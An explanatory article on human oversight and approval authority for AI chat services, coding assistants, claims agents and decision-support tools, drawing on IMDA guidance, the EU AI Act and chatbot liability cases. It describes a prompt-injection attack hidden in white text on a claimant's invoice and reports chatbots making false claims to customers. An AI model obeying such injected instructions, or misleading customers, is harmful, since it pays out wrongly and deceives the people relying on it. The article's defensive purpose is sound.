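# Oversight and approval authority for AI chat services, coding assistants, workflow agents and decision-support systems

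## What oversight and approval authority are, and the four kinds of deployment

Oversight of an AI system means the arrangements people use to watch it, check its work, correct it or stop it. Approval authority is the recognised power of a named person or role to permit the launch of a system, a later change to it, or a single action it proposes. Organisations need both for their own staff. For example, a supervisor looks over a clerk's files, and only certain people may sign for a large payment. Organisations also need both for large language models, which produce text and code in response to instructions, because one model can answer customers, write programs, pay bills and advise managers inside the same company. Somebody has to decide who oversees each of these uses and who has approval authority over it.

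### Oversight, authority and accountability

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Under this definition, an organisation must deliberately choose people for oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure, so an employee who happens to notice a mistake does not count. Several people at different levels may share the work. They monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, fixed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm rarer and less severe, so a formal oversight role is not enough on its own.

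*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines four terms that help describe approval authority more precisely for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by operating other software. Authority is the whole range of resources a party may use and effects it may produce. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant hands part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant. All four terms rely on the difference between what a system is able to do and what it is allowed to do. An agent with access to a payment tool can pay any sum the tool accepts, but it may pay only what someone with authority has allowed.

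*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) treats correctness and authority as separate questions, because a model can be accurate and highly confident about a decision that somebody else has the authority to make.

Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome. The accountable owner of a deployment is the named person who answers for how the organisation uses the system and for the system's effects. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an example at the accounting firm PwC, which uses agents in Singapore to draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the application is used responsibly and has human oversight. A technical team builds and monitors the application, and staff who want to use a draft must review and approve it first. The person who approves a page is therefore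 different from the person who answers for the whole arrangement, which is normal and works well enough as long as each can do their part.

### How they come apart

A hypothetical insurer uses one model in four ways. A chat service on its website handles 10,000 conversations a day. A coding assistant helps 120 engineers. An agent pays 1,000 claims a day. An underwriting adviser makes 400 recommendations a day to the staff who decide which risks to insure and at what price.

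Suppose the claims agent has to wait for a handler to click "approve" before each payment. The handler has a quota, sees only a name and a sum, and can refuse a payment only by starting a dispute with her manager. She therefore has no real control over the payments. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, deny that such a person is an overseer, because she exercises no judgement when she clicks, even though the process requires her click.

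Higher up in an organization, people can instead be responsible for an agent they can't stop. The insurer's director of claims answers to the board for every payment, but an outside vendor runs the agent and only the vendor's engineers can switch it off. Gaube and colleagues warn that this kind of structure creates an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

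The handler and the director would need what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action. Gaube and colleagues add willingness and cost, which are easy to forget. A director who has a stop button may still hesitate to press it if doing so leaves a thousand customers unpaid that day.

Authority on paper can also differ from authority in practice. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that sets up an agent to pre-approve discounts, using the list of roles in its software. The person whose judgement the company relies on has no formal authority in that software, so the agent follows the documented policy rather than the way the company actually decides.

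### Who builds the system and who uses it

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines the two main parties (European Commission, *Article 3*). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

One company can be both provider and deployer. If the insurer buys a finished coding assistant and gives it to its engineers, it is a deployer. If it builds its own claims agent on an AI developer's model and runs that agent under its own name, it is probably also the agent's provider, because putting a system into service under the Act includes supplying it for one's own use. The distinction matters because the provider controls the design and updates, while the deployer controls who uses the system, on what data and with which permissions.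 IMDA holds that deployers stay accountable for what their agents do, even where other companies supply the parts, and advises them to settle each side's duties by contract.

### What a system can do, and how far it runs alone

IMDA distinguishes a system's action-space from its autonomy, though people often lump the two together as "how autonomous it is". Action-space is the range of actions open to a system, given its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is how far the system chooses its own steps without a person's involvement. A coding system that may search and read every file on its own initiative, but can't change any of them, has a small action-space and a fair amount of autonomy. A system that may browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, has a much larger action-space and much less autonomy.

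IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, ordered from least to most agent autonomy. At the first level, the agent proposes and a person reviews every action. At the second, the agent and a person work together, and the person approves significant steps such as writing to a database. At the third, the agent does the work and stops only at critical points, such as before a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent runs without approvals, and people at most audit its actions afterwards.

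In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue for judging the whole configured system, *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), not just the model. *M* is the model. *H* is the harness, the surrounding software that supplies instructions, memory, tools and approval steps. *E* is the environment in which the system acts, and *U* is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The insurer's four uses share the same model but differ in nearly everything else. Zhu and Cai also distinguish *U* from the people a system affects, such as a policyholder whose claim the agent handles, because those people may bear the consequences without having delegated anything.

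### Three times to intervene

People can intervene before launch, before an action takes effect, or after it.

Before launch, people decide whether the system should run at all and set the limits within which it may act. Baum and Laux call setting such limits anticipatory oversight, provided that people look at how the system behaves and revise the limits accordingly. If nobody can revisit a choice, it is design rather than oversight. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate this way, by approving rules instead of every individual act. The system may act within the agreed limits, must ask when it reaches the boundary, and must escalate or leave alone anything beyond it. Typical limits are "draft but do not send" and "recommend but do not approve". The weakness is that nobody can foresee everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell,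 Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that because developers build agents to be flexible, no test before launch can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take.

Before an action takes effect, a person can act as what Baum and Laux call a gate or a switch. A gate is an approval checkpoint, where the system stops until an authorised person permits the next action. A switch is a veto, where the system carries on unless someone intervenes. If the reviewer goes home early, payments stop under a gate but go out unchecked under a switch. The review need not be immediate. If the insurer holds a day's payments overnight and a handler checks the batch in the morning, she is still intervening beforehand, because no money has moved.

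After the system acts, people read logs, audit samples and look for patterns. They may be able to reverse a mistake, but the main use of this review is to change what the system does next. It also reveals things that no single case shows. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which a reviewer can judge only across many decisions.

### The four kinds of deployment

The insurer's four uses represent four common kinds of deployment, and IMDA's case studies include a similar real system for each. Stability Solutions, a data-infrastructure company, runs an external chat agent that answers questions about its products. Tencent's engineers use CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that can plan, write, test and deploy software. Dayos, an automation company, has an agent that handles its internal IT requests and resolves the simplest 60% without an engineer. Bank of Singapore,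 a subsidiary of OCBC, uses a decision-support system to draft memos on where a client's wealth comes from, and human reviewers give final approval.

| Deployment | What it produces | Who is affected | How fast an error takes effect | Who sees the error first | The insurer's volume (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External chat service | Answers to people outside the organisation | Customers and anyone else who asks | As soon as the reader relies on the answer | The customer, who often can't recognise it | 10,000 conversations a day |
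| Coding assistant | Code, changes to code, commands | The engineer, then everyone who depends on the software | Usually at release; at once if the assistant can run commands on live systems | The engineer | 120 engineers |
| Workflow automation agent | Finished actions in other systems | The people whose cases it handles, and the organisation's accounts | Within seconds | Often nobody | 1,000 claims a day |
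| Decision-support system | Scores, rankings, recommendations | The person about whom somebody is deciding | When the decision-maker acts on it | The decision-maker | 400 recommendations a day |

Actual products often straddle these rows, as a chat service does once it can also issue refunds.

### One wrong statement about cover

Suppose the insurer's standard home policy covers damage from a burst pipe but not from a slow leak. An outdated summary in the company's document store lists slow leaks as covered. All four systems use that store.

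On the website, a customer asks about a damp patch under her sink, and the chat service tells her she has cover. She puts off the repair. She is the first to see the error but has no way of recognising it. The insurer finds out months later, when it refuses her claim and she produces the transcript.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while arranging travel after his grandmother's death. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not permit. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* puts the damages at $650.88. The law firm McMillan's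 *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI, so the case is weak evidence of how often language models make such mistakes. It is better evidence of who is responsible for them, since the tribunal saw no difference between a chatbot and a static web page.

In the engineering department, the same summary leads the coding assistant to write a rule that marks slow-leak claims as valid. The engineer reads the code and finds it tidy, and the tests pass because the assistant wrote them from the same summary. She is competent to approve the code, but the people who own the policy wording decide what the policy covers. If nobody asks them, the error takes effect at release and applies to every claim the software processes.

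The claims agent simply pays, so if 2% of its claims involve slow leaks, it makes 20 wrong payments a day, or 140 a week. Customers rarely complain about receiving money, so the company has to find the error itself. If it checks a random sample of 50 payments each week, the sample will contain one wrong payment on average, and in more than a third of weeks it will contain none. If the error in the summary had instead made the agent refuse valid claims, angry customers would have complained within days.

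The underwriting adviser, working from the same summary, recommends a higher premium for a house with old pipes. Old pipes sound risky, and the underwriter agrees. The applicant pays extra for cover she doesn't have, and she never sees the recommendation.

Even the rule that sounds safest, requiring a person to approve every output before it takes effect, would work differently across the four deployments. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 conversations a day would take about 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts, and customers would have to wait for replies. Checking 1,000 claims a day would take about four people, which the insurer might think worth the money. The rule would change little for code and underwriting, because an engineer and an underwriter already stand between the output and its effect, and both let the error through.

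Automation bias and approval fatigue in human reviewers make the rule worse than it looks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this tendency. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with many similar approval requests. The underwriter is exposed to automation bias, and a claims handler with several hundred near-identical payments to approve is exposed to both.

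A lighter rule, such as a weekly check of a sample, may be tolerable for routine chat answers. But it comes too late for payments, because the money has already gone, and it may come too late for code if the release has already happened.

Each error also needs a different repair. Correcting the summary stops new wrong answers on the website, but somebody still has to trace the customers who relied on the old ones. The faulty rule stays in the claims software until an engineer removes it. The director of claims decides whether to recover the 140 payments, and the head of underwriting, who may not yet know that anything is wrong, decides whether to reopen the premiums.

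## Deciding which rules a deployment needs

The insurer can't write sensible rules until it has sorted its deployments. Product names are a poor guide, because two "chat assistants" may differ only in that one can reach a payment tool, and that difference matters more than everything they share. It is better to sort deployments first by what the system can do, then by whom it can hurt and how badly, and finally by how closely people can watch it.

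IMDA's framework for agents treats risk as a function of impact (how bad an error would be) and likelihood (how probable one is), and lists five factors for each. It gives no weights for combining them, so an organisation has to choose its own order. The framework is legally non-binding guidance. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Many of its examples are companies' accounts of their own systems, so it is better evidence of companies' practices than of how well those practices work.

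### Five questions about any deployment

Somebody who knows the system should start by listing every database, account and outside service it can reach, and noting whether it can only read each one or also change it. The list should record what the software allows, regardless of the model's instructions. IMDA prefers access controls, which prevent an agent from calling a tool, to prompts that tell it not to. If the insurer's claims agent holds a password that can edit the whole customer database, the list should include that access, even if the agent's instructions mention only payments. The list for a computer-use agent, which works a screen and keyboard as a person would, will be very long because the agent can do nearly anything its user account can.

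The next factor is who the system affects, including people who never use it. The underwriting adviser has a small group of users, but its advice affects thousands of applicants. An agent that can read customer files also affects everyone in those files, because it could leak them. IMDA counts the risk as higher if the agent's memory carries sensitive data from one session to the next. The rules also depend on how much error the work can tolerate. Payments can tolerate less than summaries of internal meetings, because a flawed payment loses somebody money and a flawed summary is only a nuisance.

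Severity and reversibility need separate assessments. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that sends emails to outsiders. Some actions, such as signing a contract or making a sale, are hard to undo because they create obligations. Multiplying likelihood by impact hides how reversible an error is. An error that costs €20 and happens 500 times a year costs the insurer €10,000, the same as a single €10,000 error. Reviewing a sample each week will probably catch the small, frequent error in time to fix its cause, but it can't prevent the single large one because the review happens afterwards.

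Exposure to untrusted input is easy to underestimate. Untrusted input is text or data from outside the organisation's control, and it may contain instructions that the model then follows, an attack known as prompt injection. A public chat service clearly faces this risk, but so does the claims agent, which never talks to customers but reads the invoices and photographs that claimants send in. A plumber's invoice could include an instruction to approve the claim, written in white text on a white background. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route by which untrusted data can move through a system. The map should continue until it reaches a tool that can change something.

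The last question is whether a person can realistically review each step, because only the earlier answers show which steps need review. Dayos considers a similar question, along with severity and reversibility, for every type of IT ticket before its agent may handle it. If an error would be severe and permanent and nobody can realistically check for it, the organisation should take the tool away or use ordinary software with fixed rules instead of relying on a token review. IMDA says such software suits some tasks better than an agent does.

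IMDA's remaining factors mostly affect how far to trust the answers. Agents are less predictable when tasks are long and complicated or when several agents work together, because an early mistake can grow. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure leads to excessive orders in later steps. An outside vendor may also limit what the organisation can see. The insurer that can't inspect its vendor's claims agent should assume that its list of the agent's tools and permissions is incomplete.

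For the insurer, a first pass might look like this. All entries are illustrative.

| Deployment | What it can change | Worst plausible error | Untrusted input | Can a person review each step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External chat service | Nothing | Many customers rely on a wrong answer about cover | Everything customers type | No |
| Coding assistant | Code in a test copy of the software | A faulty rule reaches release | Public code and web pages | Yes, before release |
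| Claims agent | Payments and claim records | Wrong payments or refusals by the hundred | Claim forms, invoices, photographs | Yes, but it takes about four full-time staff |
| Underwriting adviser | Nothing directly | Wrong or unfair prices for a whole group | Application forms | Yes, if underwriters have time to read the file |

### From the answers to a level of involvement

The answers should lead to one of IMDA's four levels of human involvement, which run from a person approving every action to a person auditing afterwards. Setting a level for each type of action is better than setting one for the whole system. The claims agent can look up policies and pay claims under €500 without approval, but it needs a handler's approval to pay larger claims. It should probably never refuse a claim without a handler's approval, because a refusal may leave somebody with a flooded kitchen and no money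 to repair it. It should not have a tool for changing customers' bank details.

IMDA cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a paper by Feng and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The paper has five levels instead of IMDA's four, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. IMDA's scheme has no separate level for the consultant, who supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads the work. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. An organisation can therefore run a very capable model at a low level of autonomy, and it doesn't have to raise the level when a better model comes out.

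An agent's level can also determine who must approve its launch. The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency based on their permissions, data use and human oversight, among other factors. According to IMDA, agents at the lower levels get lightweight approval, and those at the middle levels go through MSD's established AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go through enterprise architecture review, where specialists check how a system fits with the company's other systems, and through testing where appropriate. For the highest levels, MSD also wants software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and it is installing this software before it enables those levels.

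With separate routes, a harmless drafting tool doesn't wait in the same queue as an agent that can alter trial documents. But a team in a hurry has a reason to understate its agent's level, so the person who assigns the level should not be the person who wants the launch. MSD's published account has no error figures for the different routes, so we can't tell from it whether the light route has too few checks.

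MSD has another default that any organisation could copy. When business software comes with a built-in agent, MSD confines the agent to the vendor's own product unless it decides otherwise. The vendor has tested the agent there, but probably not with other vendors' systems.

### The EU's high-risk test

An organisation covered by the AI Act must also determine whether its system falls in the Act's high-risk category. High-risk systems bring extra duties for providers and deployers, which for most stand-alone systems begin in December 2027. The most detailed guide to the category is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines had not been finalised by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even the final version would not be binding, and only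 the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The provider carries out the test before it puts the system on the market or into service. The test is based on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't exclude them from that purpose if the advertising promotes them. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose.

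Under one of Article 6's two routes, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that a component can qualify because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency qualifies on the second ground, since a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

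The other route is Annex III, an exhaustive list of particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. For insurers, the relevant entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individual people in life and health insurance. The European Commission states that home and motor insurance fall outside it. Software that assesses whether a claim is valid or how much to pay also falls outside it, even in health insurance.

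None of the insurer's four systems is therefore currently high-risk under the Act. If the company began selling life insurance and used the same adviser to price it, the adviser would become high-risk. The claims agent still would not, even though it moves more money, and moves it faster, than anything else in the company. The Act's categories determine legal duties, and it would be a serious mistake to read "not high-risk" as permission to do without approval checkpoints.

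Human involvement, such as having a person click "approve", doesn't take a system off the Annex III list. The European Commission reasons that a person's presence cannot change the system's purpose, and it treats oversight as a duty that follows from the classification.

Article 6(3) does let a provider exempt a system on the list if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
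- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, without changing the conclusion.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that apply.

The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. Its test in each case is whether the software's output materially influences the decision. In hiring, for example, software that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt, but it is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself or assesses CVs against the description it wrote. Converting CVs to a common format counts as preparatory work, unlike scoring applicants' suitability.

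A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from past hiring decisions. The tool might meet the third condition, but it gets no exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. An advisory system that estimates an applicant's risk of death from her age, health and habits would get no exemption either.

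A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies, which is a weakness, but market surveillance authorities can review that decision, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Deployers can check the database before they buy.

Organisations that think of themselves as users can also end up with a provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists two ways this can easily happen: using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, and building an agent for such a purpose. If one of the insurer's personnel managers pastes 40 CVs into the company's general assistant and asks for a ranking, the insurer may become the provider of a high-risk system, even though she hasn't installed or bought anything.

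### Deployments that belong to two kinds

Suppose the insurer lets its chat service refund premiums to customers who cancel a policy. The service still needs every rule for chat services, and now also needs those for agents that move money: a hard limit on each refund, an approval checkpoint above a set sum, and a record of each payment. The checkpoint adds a manageable amount of work. If 3% of the 10,000 daily conversations lead to a refund request, checking all 300 at two minutes each takes ten hours, a little more than one person's working day.

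The refund limit has to sit in the payment software, because a customer who can persuade the model to ignore its instructions can now persuade it to pay. That limit doesn't stop the service from telling a customer that €900 is on its way when it can pay only €200. The insurer could then face a dispute over the other €700, much as Air Canada did over a fare, so the service still needs the rules for accurate answers as well as those for payments. IMDA also points out that a support agent may grant refunds to close complaints quickly while a second agent blocks refunds above a threshold. One accountable owner should decide which agent prevails.

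Refunding home-insurance premiums is not an Annex III use under the EU AI Act. The Act's transparency rules do apply, and since 2 August 2026 they have required that people be told they are dealing with an AI system. The insurer remains the deployer even if a vendor runs the service, because a deployer doesn't necessarily need technical control, according to *Label Me This* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker's reading of the European Commission's transparency guidelines.

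The classification would change if the chat service began asking customers about their health and quoting prices for life cover. Splitting the work between a chat agent that collects the answers and a pricing agent that uses them wouldn't prevent the change. The European Commission treats linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it explicitly includes agents that work together.

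A coding assistant with production credentials, the keys or passwords that open the live systems customers depend on, is a more dangerous combination. Suppose an engineer on night duty gives the assistant her credentials to find out why claims have stopped going through. Until then, the assistant proposed changes and she read them before release. Now it can run a command that deletes a table of claims, and the command takes effect without going through code review. The assistant may also be reading error logs that contain text typed by customers, which exposes it to untrusted input.

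IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The rule is sound but restricts little here, because an engineer on night duty may have access to nearly everything. The assistant needs the rules for a workflow automation agent with a very large action space. It should have its own identity and temporary, read-only access to the live system. Any repair should go through the normal release process or, in an emergency, a second engineer should approve the exact command. Dayos is stricter and keeps its agent away from production deployments altogether. Annex III has no entry for repairing an insurer's software, so the legal test does not cover what may be the riskiest arrangement in the company.

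The risk in the third mixture doesn't show on an organisation chart. Suppose the underwriters accept 398 of the adviser's 400 recommendations each day. The adviser may be excellent, or the underwriters may have stopped reading, and the insurer can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone. Until it finds out, it should plan as if the adviser sets the prices and add the rules it would want for an agent working alone, such as a hard limit on how far a recommendation can move a premium and a regular comparison of prices across groups of applicants.

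The acceptance rate matters much less in law. If the adviser prices life insurance, it is high-risk whether the underwriters follow it always or only half the time. The European Commission holds that a system that produces a specific recommendation on a case plays a decisive role, so it can't count as preparatory. In one of the Commission's hiring examples, a ranking system is high-risk even though recruiters are free to override its ranking.

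### What the rules should attach to

These cases reflect a disagreement about whether a rule should depend on the use, the individual action or the system's capability. The AI Act doesn't settle on one. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The case for basing rules on use is that the same output can be trivial or life-changing depending on what somebody does with it. The personnel manager with her 40 CVs took no action that a payment limit or an access control would stop, and the model had not become more capable, so only a rule about hiring would cover what she did. Uses are also fairly stable, and an organisation can name an owner for each one before launch. However, a use is a broad label. "Claims handling" covers both looking up a policy and emptying an account, and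 the coding assistant's use stayed the same when it received the production credentials. People also find uses for general-purpose systems that nobody wrote down.

Attaching rules to actions fits the way companies already control their staff. A payment of €5,000 needs a signature whoever proposes it, and the same checkpoint can serve a clerk, a chat service and a claims agent. It also directs people's attention to points where they can still prevent harm. But actions that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. If the approval limit is €500, ten payments of €490 get through. Reading a customer's file and sending an email are both normal, but together they can be a data breach. Action rules also do little to control advice, since the underwriting adviser only makes recommendations.

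People who would regulate by capability argue that the other two approaches require someone to predict a system's uses or list its actions, whereas an attacker or a malfunction can make the system do anything it is able to do. The European Commission partly accepts this argument, since it counts high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given a system's capabilities, towards its intended purpose. The argument is strongest for agents with broad tools, whose possible actions are hard to list in full. It fails when capability refers only to the model. The insurer's four deployments would then all get the same rules because they share one model. A weak model with a payment tool can also lose more money than a strong model with no tools. Capability is useful here only if it refers to the whole configured system, as Zhu and Cai propose.

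Approvals within an organisation should depend mainly on the action, because a named person can permit or refuse an action at a particular moment. Capability should be considered first, since the surest way to control a dangerous tool is not to connect it. The use determines which laws apply and who is accountable for the outcome. It also has to be the basis for rules about advice, where there may be no action to stop. When the three lead to different requirements, the insurer should follow the strictest one until somebody with the authority to relax it has put the reason in writing.

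## Overseeing external chat services

The insurer's chat service handles 10,000 conversations a day with people who expect an answer within seconds. If staff had to read every reply before it went out, the service would be too slow and would work like an ordinary help desk with AI-written drafts. The people in charge therefore have to use their authority earlier, by approving the launch, the documents the service searches, its instructions, the topics it may discuss and the promises it may make. Once the service is running, they can read samples and take over the conversations that need a person.

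### What people can approve in advance

No single manager knows enough to approve all of this. At the insurer, the work might divide as follows.

| What needs approval | Who approves it | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Head of customer service, as accountable owner | Results on several hundred realistic questions, each asked more than once; a rehearsal of the handover to staff; a working off switch |
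| Source documents | The owner of each policy wording | A list of everything the service can search, with versions and expiry dates |
| Instructions to the model | Head of customer service, on a proposal from the technical team | Answers to the same test questions before and after the change |
| Permitted topics | Compliance, with the manager of the product concerned | Attempts to lead the service off its topics |
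| Promises | Whoever could sign the same promise in a letter | The exact wording, the rule behind it and the likely cost |

Test questions should be worded the way customers write, for example "kitchen floor damp for weeks am i ok" rather than "does my policy cover gradual escape of water". IMDA recommends testing on varied data in conditions close to real use. It also recommends running the same test several times with small changes, because a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

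Even a good test set won't anticipate everything 10,000 people type in a day, so IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout. The insurer could offer the service to 5% of visitors for the first fortnight. A little over two full-time staff could then read all of the roughly 500 conversations a day. Staff won't be able to read every conversation after the full launch, so it is worth assigning good reviewers to the first fortnight.

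Source documents need an expiry date as well as an approver. IMDA describes a failure at Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agents fill in security questionnaires for a financial institution. During development, an agent gave inaccurate answers when its document store held several versions of the same document, some of them expired. The team labelled the documents by version and expiry date, among other things, so that ordinary software passed on only the current and relevant ones, instead of telling the agent to prefer the newest version. The insurer's outdated summary, which lists slow leaks as covered, is the same kind of fault, and the same fix would work.

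A chatbot can still give false answers when its source documents are correct. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German beauty clinic, whether its managing directors, "Dr Rick" and "Dr Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were, and in reply to further questions gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. According to the judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which sued the clinic, Aesthetify said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own material, such as web pages and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false claim about the directors' qualifications. The website had at some point mentioned specialists among the clinic's other doctors, and the model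 may have confused the directors with them. A manager who approved every page would have missed the error, but might have caught it by asking the chatbot about the two directors.

Instructions to the model are easy to change, which makes them risky. A sentence that makes the service friendlier might also make it agree more readily that a loss is covered. The team should rerun the full set of test questions after each change, however small. IMDA prefers restrictions in the system to instructions in the prompt. The insurer can apply this to permitted topics by leaving its life insurance documents out of the store. The model may still talk about life insurance from its general training, so the service also needs a filter that recognises the topic and sends the customer elsewhere.

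Promises are the hardest to settle, because customers ask about cover and the safest rule is for the service never to discuss it. A workable compromise lets the service explain the policy in wording the policy's owner has approved, with a link to the clause, and leaves any decision about a particular loss to a claims handler. For example, the service may say that the home policy excludes slow leaks, but it may not tell a customer with a damp patch under her sink that she has cover, because it doesn't know where the water is coming from.

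### Who answers for a wrong answer

Air Canada was held responsible for a promise its chatbot made by mistake. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim the bereavement discount up to 90 days after his flight, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*. He applied less than a week after buying his ticket and enclosed his grandmother's death certificate. The airline refused, and he spent another two and a half months trying to get part of his money back. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a BC man the wrong information* reports that he sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation in February 2023. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still didn't pay. According to Business Law Today, its representative pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update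 the chatbot.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. In his commentary on the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, the lawyer Barry Sookman writes that Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline replied that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure and could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

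The tribunal took the last argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The argument about the other page also failed, because Air Canada couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its site more than another, or check one against the other. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full fare. According to Mondaq, it awarded him essentially the difference between the two fares.

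The decision leaves several questions open. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so nobody examined what testing would have counted as reasonable care. Sookman expects later cases to depend on that question. The airline also doesn't seem to have relied on any terms of use that disclaimed liability, so the insurer can't learn from this case whether a line reading "answers may contain errors" would protect it. The tribunal didn't have to divide responsibility between the company that runs a chatbot and the firms that supply it. Sookman later added, citing National Magazine, that the chatbot reportedly didn't use AI. The case was also a small claim, and National Magazine doubts that a small claims court will set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

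The principle is much older than chatbots, though. Sookman cites a 1972 American case in which an appeal court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal its computer had made.

German courts have since decided cases that do involve AI. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify. The clinic had argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, that no human decided any individual answer, and that the public knows AI systems make mistakes. The court nevertheless treated the answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct, because the clinic ran the chatbot and could control how it communicated. As evidence of that control, the court pointed to changes Aesthetify had made after the consumer association's warning letter. The clinic had added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed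 the word from replies. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach.

Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* notes that, under the Hamm court's reasoning, a company's precautions would be relevant if it had created a risk that a third party would break the rules, but the court did not regard an AI system as a third party. Evidence of careful testing might therefore help a company accused of negligence in British Columbia but do little for one facing an injunction in Germany. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the Hamm judgment as not final in June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice open.

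Sixteen days after the Hamm judgment, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held a search engine's operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews. The court regarded the overviews as the operator's own content. The Hamm case concerned customer service rather than search, but both courts attributed the system's statements to the company.

### Vetting the questions

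Stability Solutions tried having staff screen messages to Howard, its first agent for outsiders, which most public chat services don't do. Staff read each message before Howard receives it, and hold back attacks and prying questions. The company's internal system, L3, consists of 26 agents that work around the clock with access to as much company information as possible. When Stability built Howard, it recognised that strangers might try to extract trade secrets or personal data, so it gave Howard a separate memory and a special dataset. The company also wrote rules into Howard's configuration about what it may disclose.

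The separate dataset is the best of these measures, because Howard can't reveal a document it has never received, and the protection takes about as much work for ten visitors as for ten thousand. Its weakness is that L3's own agents choose what goes into the dataset. An insurer that adopts this measure should have a named person approve the dataset's contents.

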